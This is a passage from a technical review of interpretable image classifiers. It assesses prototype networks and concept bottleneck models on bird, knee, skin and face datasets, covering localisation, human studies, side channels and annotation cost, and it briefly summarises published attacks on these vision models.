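To draw a patch, ProtoPNet takes a prototype's 7 by 7 map of similarities, stretches it to the size of the photograph and puts a box around the highest values. This assumes that each cell describes the part of the photograph it is stretched over.

A cell's *receptive field* is the set of pixels that can affect its features. One layer of 3 by 3 filters gives each cell a field 3 pixels wide, a second widens it to 5, and layers that shrink the grid make it grow much faster. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) calculated that in most backbones used for prototype networks, the average cell's field covers the whole photograph at the layer where the comparison happens. The smallest average they found, in VGG-19, was about 70% of the photograph. The similarity score for a box around a bird's head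 may therefore depend partly on the branch below.

A large receptive field means that distant pixels can affect a prototype's match, but not that they do. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test photograph, they found the best-matching prototype and altered only the pixels outside its box, to weaken the match as much as possible. If the box contained everything the match depended on, the similarity would stay the same. In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone, similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. TesNet's similarity fell by only 3.4%, though its accuracy dropped from 81.6% to 75.8%.

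The changes were adversarial, so these results are closer to worst cases than to everyday behaviour. Adversarial changes also cause errors in ordinary networks, which the benchmark did not include, so the drop in accuracy is not a weakness specific to prototypes. The drop in similarity does count against prototypes in particular, because it shows that the match relied on pixels outside the box.

### PixPNet

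Carmichael and colleagues' own model, *PixPNet*, cuts the backbone off at an earlier layer, where each cell still depends on a limited region of the image. It also replaces the stretched map with one based on an algorithm that traces exactly which pixels feed each cell. The new map gives that whole region the cell's similarity score and keeps the highest score where regions overlap. A species' total is the sum of its 10 similarities, so the explanation has 10 numbers instead of the 4,000 similarities and weights in ProtoPNet's last layer.

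To compare the maps, the team started from random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in the order of importance given by each map. The better map should recover the original similarity with fewer pixels. The table shows the results on full CUB photographs for three backbones, each cut at two depths.

| Backbone and cut | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, new map | Pixels needed, stretched map |
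|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-13, fifth | 33.5% | 78.1% | 29.5% | 99.2% |
| VGG-16, fourth | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG-16, fifth | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fourth | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG-19, fifth | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The new map needed fewer pixels on all ten backbones tested. Carmichael and colleagues conclude that PixPNet improves interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy". That holds against the original ProtoPNet (70.3% with VGG-16 on full photographs) but not within their own results, where cutting the same backbone one stage earlier lowers accuracy by about three points. Their most accurate PixPNet, at 81.8%, has a receptive field of 100%, so it does not localise anything. The versions with receptive fields small enough to cover only part of a bird score roughly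 three to five points below DenseNet-161, which at 80.0% was the best ordinary network in the earlier full-photograph comparison.

### Consistency and stability

If a prototype stands for a beak, it should match beaks in other photographs too. CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts, which let Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turn this into a score. They centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the prototype's strongest match and record which parts fall inside, for every test photograph of the prototype's species. The *consistency score* of a network with *M* prototypes is

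(1/M) Σⱼ 1[maxᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ 0.8],

where aᵢⱼ is the share of photographs in which part *i* falls inside the box of prototype *j*, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a species has 30 test photographs and the box contains the beak in 26 of them, the share is 87% and the prototype counts as consistent. If the best part manages only 15, it does not.

To compute the *stability score*, the team adds random noise to a copy of each photograph. The score is the share of photographs for which the box contains exactly the same parts with and without the noise, averaged over all prototypes.

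Huang and colleagues scored five published designs and their own repaired version of ProtoPNet on cropped CUB photographs. The ranges cover five backbones pretrained on ImageNet, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
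| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Repaired ProtoPNet | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

On every backbone, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed to keep to one body part.

The repair has two main components. An extra loss makes the similarities between cells in the deep grid resemble those in an early layer, where features correspond closely to positions in the picture. A new last layer computes each species' score from only that species' prototypes, so a sparrow's wing prototype can also respond to the nearly identical wing of another sparrow species. Together, the two components raised consistency by 11 to 18 points and accuracy by 1.3 to 2.0 points over the team's own baseline, a ProtoPNet with a better similarity measure and settings.

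The repaired model is also 1.7 to 7.4 points more accurate than the ordinary networks it is compared with. That lead is weaker evidence, because the ordinary networks' accuracies come from an older training procedure. They are identical to the ones Chen and colleagues published with the original ProtoPNet.

Huang and colleagues also observe that more accurate prototype networks tend to score higher on both measures, and take this as reconciling interpretability with accuracy. Their own results contain a large exception. The ensemble of five ProtoTrees that reached 87.2%, on which Nauta and colleagues had based their doubts about a trade-off, has a consistency of 16.8% and a stability of 18.5%. (The comparison may be a little unfair to ProtoTree, whose prototypes do not belong to single species as the score assumes.)

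A prototype can also score high on consistency and still give a misleading explanation. The score is based on where the match peaks on the same stretched map that Carmichael and colleagues criticise, so a prototype could peak on the head every time while its similarity depends partly on the sky. Prototypes can score high without differing from one another. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) reports that many prototypes in Huang and colleagues' repaired model land on the same body part.

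### What people make of the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain a prediction with a heat map.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones, compared with 66.0% and 62.8% for ProtoTree. In another task, they saw explanations for four candidate species, with the names hidden, and had to pick the right one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the network's prediction was correct, participants succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. They did better, at 71.2%, with GradCAM, a heat map that is computed afterwards for an ordinary network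 rather than built into it.

Participants' ratings of how alike two patches were barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06) and did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's. Across all the studies, participants still wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points in a high-risk one. These margins are larger than most of the accuracy gaps measured so far, though participants stated this preference about explanations that had often failed to help them.

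In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) object that HIVE used fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, and rectangular boxes, which can include parts the prototype barely responds to. They outlined the active region instead and asked for simpler choices. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and a small set of ImageNet animals. The participants were again Mechanical Turk workers, who first had to pass a qualification test.

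| Model | Prototype acceptable by itself | Prototype and matched region alike | Network's prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People often found a prototype sensible until they saw which region the network had matched it to. For every design, they judged the prototype and the matched region to be alike less than half the time. ProtoPNet scored higher on this measure than four of the five later designs.

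The task behind the reassuring results in the last column was easier than it sounds. Participants saw the ten most active prototypes, each with a class number and a confidence level, so they could have added up the confidence levels for each class without studying the pictures. The team also used only images for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool on CUB, ten prototypes were enough for only 12% of decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes were enough for only 39%.

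Showing only a few top prototypes can mislead in principle as well. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a small constructed example with two penguin species. In one image, the royal penguin's beak prototype scores 8, the others score at most 3, and royal wins with a total of 115 to emperor's 47. In another, the royal beak still scores highest at 8, but two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7, and emperor wins by 137 to 115. A user who sees only the top prototype gets the explanation "royal beak" both times, even though the predictions differ.

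### Classifying birds with parts of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether a bird classifier needs bird prototypes. They trained ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on vision transformers, on CUB. They then replaced every prototype with the features of the closest patch they found in photographs of cars, and fine-tuned the model. They averaged the accuracies over five runs.

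| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% | 1.5 points |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% | 2.5 points |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% | 6.7 points |

In one correct prediction, the strongest evidence was a match between a bird's eye and a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The network also matched blue birds to blue car parts.

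A likely explanation is that the last layer needs only a set of useful measurements. The distance from a bird's features to a headlight's features still carries information about the bird, and with 2,000 such distances a linear layer can separate the species. Davoodi and colleagues found a similar result without any attack. A TesNet with one prototype for each of seven animal classes reached about 88% accuracy even though its prototypes bore little resemblance to the regions they matched, because the right prototype only has to be closer than the wrong ones.

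The attack shows that accuracy is not evidence that prototypes are meaningful, though many papers on prototype networks have used it that way. It doesn't prove that normally trained prototypes are meaningless. The attack also requires full access to the model, and a user shown a whole car would notice.

PIP-Net has no projection step to exploit, so Baniecki and Biecek attacked it through its training. They trained it to reverse its diagnosis of a skin lesion whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the explanation close to the original. With a ConvNeXt backbone, the pattern changed 91% of predictions, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports that a prototype network that reads ballots was as vulnerable as ordinary models, measured by accuracy,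 to attackers who couldn't see the model's parameters.

### How much better training repairs

Defenders of prototype networks reply that these are faults of particular models, and that better training or explicit localisation can fix them with little loss of accuracy. The evidence on location largely supports them. Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise, which discourages the network from relying on distant pixels. In their test, the drop in ProtoPNet's similarity shrank from 23.7% to 5.0%, while its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.6%. TesNet's drop shrank from 3.4% to 0.1%, and its accuracy rose by a point. ProtoPool hardly improved, and the strongest version of the treatment lowered ProtoTree's accuracy by ten points, although milder versions had almost no effect on it.

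The backbone matters too. *ProtoQuant* (2026), a newer prototype design, reports an activation change of 0.07 on the same benchmark with a DeiT-Small transformer and 6.80 with a convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny. Attention lets a transformer combine information from the whole image, so a wide receptive field does not necessarily make the matches fragile.

Explicit localisation has had more mixed results. *ProtoMask*, which uses segmentation to guide its prototypes, covers more of the object than the other prototype networks in its comparison but has the lowest part consistency. *ProtoMask* also reports that PIP-Net's prototypes focus mostly on the background, and PIP-Net was the most accurate of the three models that Schlinge and colleagues trained under one protocol. *OPAL* makes its prototypes compete for each grid cell and reports higher accuracy than the corresponding ordinary networks. It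 calls the resulting patch "the exact evidence" for a prototype's contribution, but it finds that patch by rescaling grid coordinates to the photograph, which Carmichael and colleagues showed to be unreliable.

None of these repairs directly addresses whether a person would see the resemblance. TesNet was the most consistent of the published designs on all five backbones that Huang and colleagues tested. It also ranked first in Davoodi and colleagues' similarity test, but people in that test still rejected 57% of its matches.

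## How much accuracy do human-labelled concepts cost?

Concept bottleneck models replace prototypes with named concepts. In the original design, annotators mark which concepts each training picture shows, and the model learns to predict both those marks and the label.

### Two functions and three ways to train them

A CBM composes two functions, label = f(g(x)). The concept predictor g maps the input x to k concept scores, and the label predictor f maps those scores to a label. In Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, g is an Inception-v3 network with 112 outputs, one per attribute, and f is a single linear layer. A developer can turn almost any network into a CBM by resizing one layer to hold k numbers and adding a loss that trains each number to predict its concept.

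Let c be the true concept values and y the true label. L_C is the error in the concepts, summed over all k of them, and L_Y is the error in the label. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

| Scheme | Concept predictor g minimises | Label predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c), trained first | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
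| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, f learns from true concepts and receives g's imperfect predictions only at test time. In sequential training, f can adjust to the mistakes g typically makes. Joint training also lets the label loss change g, so the concept scores may drift from the annotations wherever this helps predict the label. The number λ controls how far they can drift. As it approaches 0, the model turns into the standard network, which has the narrow layer but no concepts. A very large λ gives roughly the sequential model.

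### Birds and knees

For CUB, Koh and colleagues reduced the 312 attributes to 112 and replaced each photograph's annotations with the majority vote for its species. If annotators marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow counts as having black wings.

The second task used 36,369 observations of knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who have or are at risk of knee arthritis. The model predicts how severe the arthritis is on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are graded findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. For this task, g is a ResNet-18 and f is a small three-layer network. The error measure is root mean square error (RMSE), in grades, so lower is better.

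| Model | Knees, RMSE | Birds, accuracy | Accuracy gap on birds | Relative excess error on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 76.0% | 6.5 points | 37% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 75.7% | 6.8 points | 39% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 80.1% | 2.4 points | 14% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 82.5% | – | – |
| Standard, without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 82.7% | – | – |
| Standard, with concepts as a second task | 0.425 | 83.8% | – | – |

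All three CBMs graded knees at least as well as the standard network, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. On birds, all three did worse. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable overall, which is fair for the joint model but generous for the other two, which made nearly 40% more mistakes than the standard network on birds.

The network in the last row of the table may be the best comparison. It predicts the concepts alongside the label but doesn't predict the label from them, so it benefits from the same annotations without the bottleneck. The gap on birds rises to 3.7 points for the joint model and 7.8 for the independent one when they are compared with this network. On knees, the best CBM's lead shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, so most of its advantage over the standard network probably came from the concept annotations.

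Koh and colleagues mostly leave open why the two tasks differed, but their data suggest some reasons. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the arthritis grade, so the concepts contain nearly everything that determines it. The study also recorded most of the findings only for participants with at least one clearly arthritic knee. Koh and colleagues set them to zero for everyone else, so the zeros indicate a low grade.

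The bird concepts also determine the species, at least after the majority vote. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a linear classifier trained on the true values of the 112 concepts identified every species correctly. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) got only about 37% from the individual annotations, which are much noisier. The gap on birds must therefore come from mispredicted concepts, not missing ones. The independent and sequential models got 3.4% of the concepts wrong, which is nearly four per photograph, and two similar sparrows may differ in only a few. A wrong beak score can therefore change the predicted species, whereas a slightly wrong bone spur score shifts the predicted knee grade only a little.

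Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. With d input values and a very large training set, the independent CBM's excess error (its error beyond the unavoidable noise), divided by that of the standard model, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the label and σ_C² the variance of the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.25, the ratio is at most 0.21. If the concept noise rises to 4, the bound rises to 0.80. A CBM therefore helps most when it has few concepts and annotators can judge them more reliably than the label. The derivation assumes that the concepts hold all the information about the label, and many real lists don't.

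### When the list is incomplete

Suppose a dataset has four equally common species and two yes-or-no concepts.

| Species | Striped crown | Yellow belly |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D | no | yes |

Even if the concept predictor never makes a mistake and outputs hard scores, the label predictor receives the same two values for C and D. It can classify every picture of A and B correctly, but at most half the pictures of C and D. Its accuracy is therefore at most 25% + 25% + 25% = 75%. In general, if the species are equally common and each has fixed concept values, the maximum accuracy is the number of distinct combinations of values divided by the number of species, here 3/4.

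A larger backbone or more photographs would improve the concept predictions but leave the ceiling at 75%, because the label predictor can't recover distinctions that the concepts don't make. Raising the ceiling requires either adding a concept that separates C from D or letting other information reach the label predictor. Knab and colleagues place one condition at the core of the trade-off, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) writes as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0 in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Here C stands for the concepts, Y for the label and X for the picture. He argues that real concept lists rarely meet this condition, because annotation is expensive and nobody can name every useful concept in advance.

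Marcou and colleagues measured the effect by deleting concepts. They used CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 85 concepts and 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
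| CBM with hard scores | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |

The CBM is within about a point of the unconstrained network with the full concept lists, but trails it by 17 and 24 points with the short ones. On AwA2, the short list leads to more than four times as many mistakes as the unconstrained network makes. The near-zero gap on the full CUB list is less impressive because this unconstrained network scores 14 points below Koh and colleagues' standard model.

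A simple label predictor can also limit accuracy. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a synthetic task in which the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The concepts determine the label, but no weighted sum of them can express this rule. A CBM with a linear label predictor scored 51%, about the same as guessing, while a network without concepts scored 99%.

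### Correcting concepts at test time

A CBM may regain lost accuracy when a person corrects its concept scores. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections using the dataset's annotations. They always corrected the concepts in the same order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

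For birds, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected whole groups of attributes at once, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because they chose the groups at random. They acknowledge that the results are optimistic. The simulated expert never made a mistake, and it supplied the majority-vote values for the correct species, so each correction revealed a little about which species was correct.

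The best training scheme depends on how many corrections the model will receive. On knee X-rays, the independent CBM was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were corrected, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. A joint model with a very low λ got slightly worse when corrected, because its concept scores no longer matched the named concepts well. Making the label predictor f linear also made corrections less effective, even though accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

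Correcting concepts in the sequential and joint bird models is also difficult because their label predictors take raw scores that can be any size, so there is no natural value to enter for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they converted the joint model's scores to probabilities first, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, which is about as much accuracy as the joint model had already lost to the bottleneck.

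### Birds on the wrong background

CBMs may also hold up better when test pictures differ from training pictures. Koh and colleagues tested this with *TravelingBirds*, a dataset they made by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto scenes from Places. During training, each species always appeared in the same kind of scene. For the test, they shuffled the scenes, so a cuckoo shown on forest paths in training might appear in a coffee shop.

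The standard network classified 37.3% of the test birds correctly. The sequential CBM reached 50.4%, and the joint and independent CBMs both reached 51.8%, an accuracy gap of −14.5 points. The CBMs probably did better because a forest path in the background identifies one species in the training set but is little help in predicting black wings, which many species share across many scenes. Learning the concepts therefore makes the network less likely to rely on the background.

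The protection was only partial, since the CBMs still got about half the birds wrong and their concept error was about twice as high as on ordinary CUB photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every list of concepts to help against every kind of shift. They also left the network that learns concepts as a second task out of this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the bottleneck rather than the concept labels.

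### Concept embeddings

A CBM passes one number per concept to its label predictor. *Concept embedding models* (CEMs), introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, pass a list of numbers for each concept.

For each concept, the network computes two lists from the picture, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". A small layer uses both lists to compute the concept score p, a probability between 0 and 1. The model then mixes the lists in proportion to the score:

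mixed list = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

The label predictor is again a single linear layer, but it receives the mixed lists of all the concepts. On CUB each list has 16 numbers, so 112 concepts supply 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

The extra numbers can remove the limit on accuracy in the four-species example. Suppose a photograph of species C and one of species D both score 0.9 for yellow belly, and each list has two numbers.

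| Photograph | Score p | c⁺ | c⁻ | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species C | 0.9 | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.74, 0.32) |
| Species D | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.12, 0.83) |

A user reading the scores sees no difference between the two birds, but the label predictor can distinguish them by their mixed lists. The model can now exceed 75% accuracy, but its concept scores no longer fully explain its predictions.

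To correct a concept, the user sets its score p to 1 or 0, and the label predictor receives c⁺ or c⁻ unmixed. During training, the algorithm replaces each score with its true value a quarter of the time, so the model learns to respond to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEMs with jointly trained CBMs on CUB and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using a ResNet-34 backbone. The CelebA task has 256 classes, one for each combination of eight facial attributes. The models get only six of those attributes as concepts, so even perfect hard scores would leave four possible classes for each image.

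| Model | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| CBM, hard scores | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| CBM, soft scores | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| CBM with extra unnamed numbers | 70.7% | 30.2% |
| CEM | 77.1% | 30.6% |

The CEM beats the network without concepts by 3.7 points on CUB and 3.8 on CelebA, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present as going beyond the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But that network is a weak baseline. It was trained without concept labels, and adding those labels alone improved Koh and colleagues' standard network by 1.3 points. It also scores 73.4% on CUB, lower than the 76.0% that Donnelly and colleagues list for an ordinary ResNet-34 on full photographs. The CEM is only about one point above that ResNet-34, and it is five points below Koh and colleagues' standard network, which uses a different backbone.

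The CEM's accuracy also depends little on how many concepts it has. It still reached 76.8% when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only 28 of the 112 concepts. Much of the information behind its predictions is therefore probably in the extra numbers. Saralajew and colleagues found that they could not reconstruct a CEM's predictions from its concept scores, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports, from a single training run, that a CEM leaks nearly twice as much information about the label as a plain CBM.

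CEMs respond strongly to corrections and tolerate a few wrong ones better than plain CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because even the wrong list carries information about the species. But with the full CUB list, and when the corrections are right, a plain CBM with independent training tends to improve more.

### Side channels

A more direct way around the bottleneck is a *side channel*, which gives the label predictor extra unnamed numbers z, so the prediction becomes f(g(x), z(x)). Koh and colleagues had already proposed this for incomplete concept lists and warned about its main drawback, which is that the side channel can also carry information about a named concept such as beak shape. Correcting the beak score then changes only part of what the label predictor receives about the beak. The CBM with extra unnamed numbers in the last table has such a side channel,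 and corrections improved it only slightly.

Espinosa Zarlenga's later remedy was to also compute the label during training with all the concepts set to their true values and penalise any error, so that the label predictor learns to use the concepts when they are right. With 22 CUB concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, his model reached 73.3%, while an independent CBM reached 47.6%. His model predicted the concepts about as well as the independent CBM and became more accurate when its concepts were corrected. On average, 4.3 of a species' five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the independent CBM, compared with 4.5 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starts.

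Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that such models keep the properties people value in CBMs. He argues that if the list of concepts is incomplete, any explanation based on it is partial, so one might as well choose the more accurate model. But a hard CBM's concepts fully determine its prediction, even if they describe the bird incompletely. With a side channel, the user doesn't know whether the concepts or the unnamed numbers decided a given prediction. Similar weights don't settle this, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

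In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) proposed a way to measure how much a model's predictions depend on its side channel. They run the model once as usual and once with the side channel fixed at a value that doesn't depend on the picture, such as its average over the training set. Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of pictures for which both runs give the same label. If the label changes for 300 of 1,000 pictures, the score is 70%, and the formula they use gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points on either side. The score is easiest to interpret when there are many classes, since two unrelated predictions on a yes-or-no question often agree by chance.

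The difference between the two runs can also be a penalty during training, with a weight that sets how much accuracy to give up for independence from the side channel. Debot and Marra tested five designs, including CEMs, on CelebA and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Without the penalty, the most accurate models relied heavily on their side channels, even on the addition task, where the concepts are the digits themselves and the side channel is unnecessary.

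With the penalty, models with a neural network as label predictor could add the digits accurately from the concepts alone. Models with simpler, more readable label predictors had to choose between good accuracy that depended entirely on the side channel and poor accuracy without it. The reason is the same as in the "exactly one of two" task, where a linear predictor needs someone to work out the combination for it. A side channel can supply such combinations, so a model may depend on one even when its concept list is complete. (One of the simpler designs did reach near-perfect accuracy without its side channel after Debot and Marra gave it rules from decision trees.)

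The penalty can barely reduce accuracy when the concepts are informative. On CelebA, a linear model with a side channel scored 84.9% without the penalty and 84.8% with it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for judging whether a face is young were on unnamed numbers. The penalty moved them to concepts such as grey hair.

Marcou and colleagues took a different approach, which is to make the side channel respond to corrections. Their *Residual Stochastic CBM* treats the scores of the concepts and of 20 unnamed variables as jointly Gaussian, and for each picture it estimates how they vary together. When a user corrects the concepts, the expected values of the unnamed variables shift by

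Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (corrected concept scores − predicted concept scores),

where Σ_cc holds the covariances among the concepts and Σ_rc those between the unnamed variables and the concepts. With one concept of variance 1 and one unnamed variable whose covariance with it is 0.5, raising the concept score by 2 raises the unnamed variable by 1. If the covariance is zero, the unnamed variable stays where it was.

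With the short lists, this model reached 68.2% on CUB and 91.8% on AwA2, compared with 47.9% and 68.2% for the hard CBM and 64.8% and 91.9% for a CEM. It therefore recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the missing concepts. Its accuracy on CUB exceeds 90% after a user corrects all 22 concepts. Larger side channels required training with true concepts, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy. Without it, corrections hardly changed the model's accuracy when it had 500 unnamed variables.

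On AwA2, a linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts scores only 76.2%, so at least 15 of the model's 91.8 points must come from the side channel. The side channel has 20 unnamed variables, each either 0 or 1 when it reaches the label predictor, and six of them are enough to give each of the 50 animals its own code. Marcou and colleagues measured accuracy, concept prediction and the response to corrections, but not how often the unnamed variables decide the label, which Debot and Marra's score would measure.

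## What do concept annotations cost, and how good are they?

Annotators have to spend time labelling the concepts these models use. Wrong labels also make the model less accurate, a loss that labelling budgets don't include.

### The size of the job

CUB has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, so labelling it in full takes 3,677,856 yes-or-no judgements. Each photograph had one labeller, a Mechanical Turk worker who also rated their certainty about each attribute from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite).

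*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that needed experts to annotate it. It combines 3,230 images from one collection of skin disease photographs with 656 from another. The 48 concepts are terms dermatologists use to describe what they see, such as plaque, scale and ulcer. Two dermatologists chose the terms, and one with six years' experience labelled the images.

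| | CUB | SkinCon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 11,788 | 3,886 | reported |
| Concepts | 312 | 48 | reported |
| Who labelled each image | one crowd worker | one dermatologist | reported |
| Judgements | 3,677,856 | 186,528 | computed |
| Hours | 1,022, at one second per judgement | 65, at one minute per image | computed from assumed speeds |
| Pay | $10,200, at $10 an hour | $9,700, at $150 an hour | computed from assumed wages |

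Under these assumptions the two datasets cost about the same, although SkinCon needs a twentieth as many judgements. The totals depend on the assumed speeds, so a dermatologist who took two minutes per image would cost twice as much.

*Measuring What Matters* estimates that labelling *m* concepts costs *m* times as much as one label. That is probably too high, because an annotator looks at each picture once and ticks only the concepts that are present. In a sample of 323 SkinCon images, the dermatologist ticked 1,082 concepts, or between three and four per image on average. Some of this work is also wasted. In their own models, Daneshjou and colleagues used only the 22 of 48 concepts that appear in at least 50 of the 3,230 images.

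A board-certified dermatologist reviewed the same 323 images and agreed with 97.6% of the ticks. The reviewer only marked which existing ticks were correct, so this check could not reveal concepts that the first dermatologist had missed. In a stricter test, two dermatologists labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If that figure counts all 48 concepts for every image, it is only slightly higher than the agreement from ticking nothing, which would be about 93% because so few concepts are present in any one image.

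### From 312 attributes to 112

Most CBM research on CUB uses species-level labels that Koh and colleagues made from the workers' labels by majority vote. They then dropped attributes that were present in too few species, which left 112.

Voting removes random mistakes very well. Each species has about 59 photographs, and if workers made independent errors 20% of the time, a vote across all 59 would be wrong less than once in a million. But voting also erases real differences between photographs. If 35 photographs of a species show males with a red crown and 24 show females without one, all 24 females get the label "red crown". A bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch also gets the leg colour of its species.

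Saralajew and colleagues audited CUB and found that the species-level labels agree with the workers' labels on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so about 20 of the 112 concepts differ for a typical photograph. Keeping only the annotations that workers were certain of raised agreement to just 84% and discarded about 45% of the pairs, so hesitant guesses are not the main cause of the disagreements. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked the concept as present but the species-level label was "absent".

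A model that reproduced the workers' labels perfectly would therefore score only 82% on the species-level labels. The CBM in the audit scored 94.6%, which it could reach only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. The same model scored 81.1% on the workers' labels. A CBM trained on workers' labels scored 80.0% on workers' labels and 84.1% on species-level labels, perhaps because training averaged out some of the workers' errors.

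### Naming the species from the annotations alone

The audit also tested how well classifiers could predict the species from the workers' labels. Saralajew and colleagues gave the classifiers the true per-image labels for the 112 concepts, without the pictures. The best classifier, a small neural network, named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. When they left out attributes marked as not visible, the network's score stayed the same, while decision trees reached 36.0% and a linear classifier 32.5%. Using only the annotations that workers were certain of lowered the best score to 25.3%, because it removed so much information.

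With the species-level labels, the same 112 concepts are enough to identify every species, because each species has its own fixed pattern of concepts and a classifier only has to look it up.

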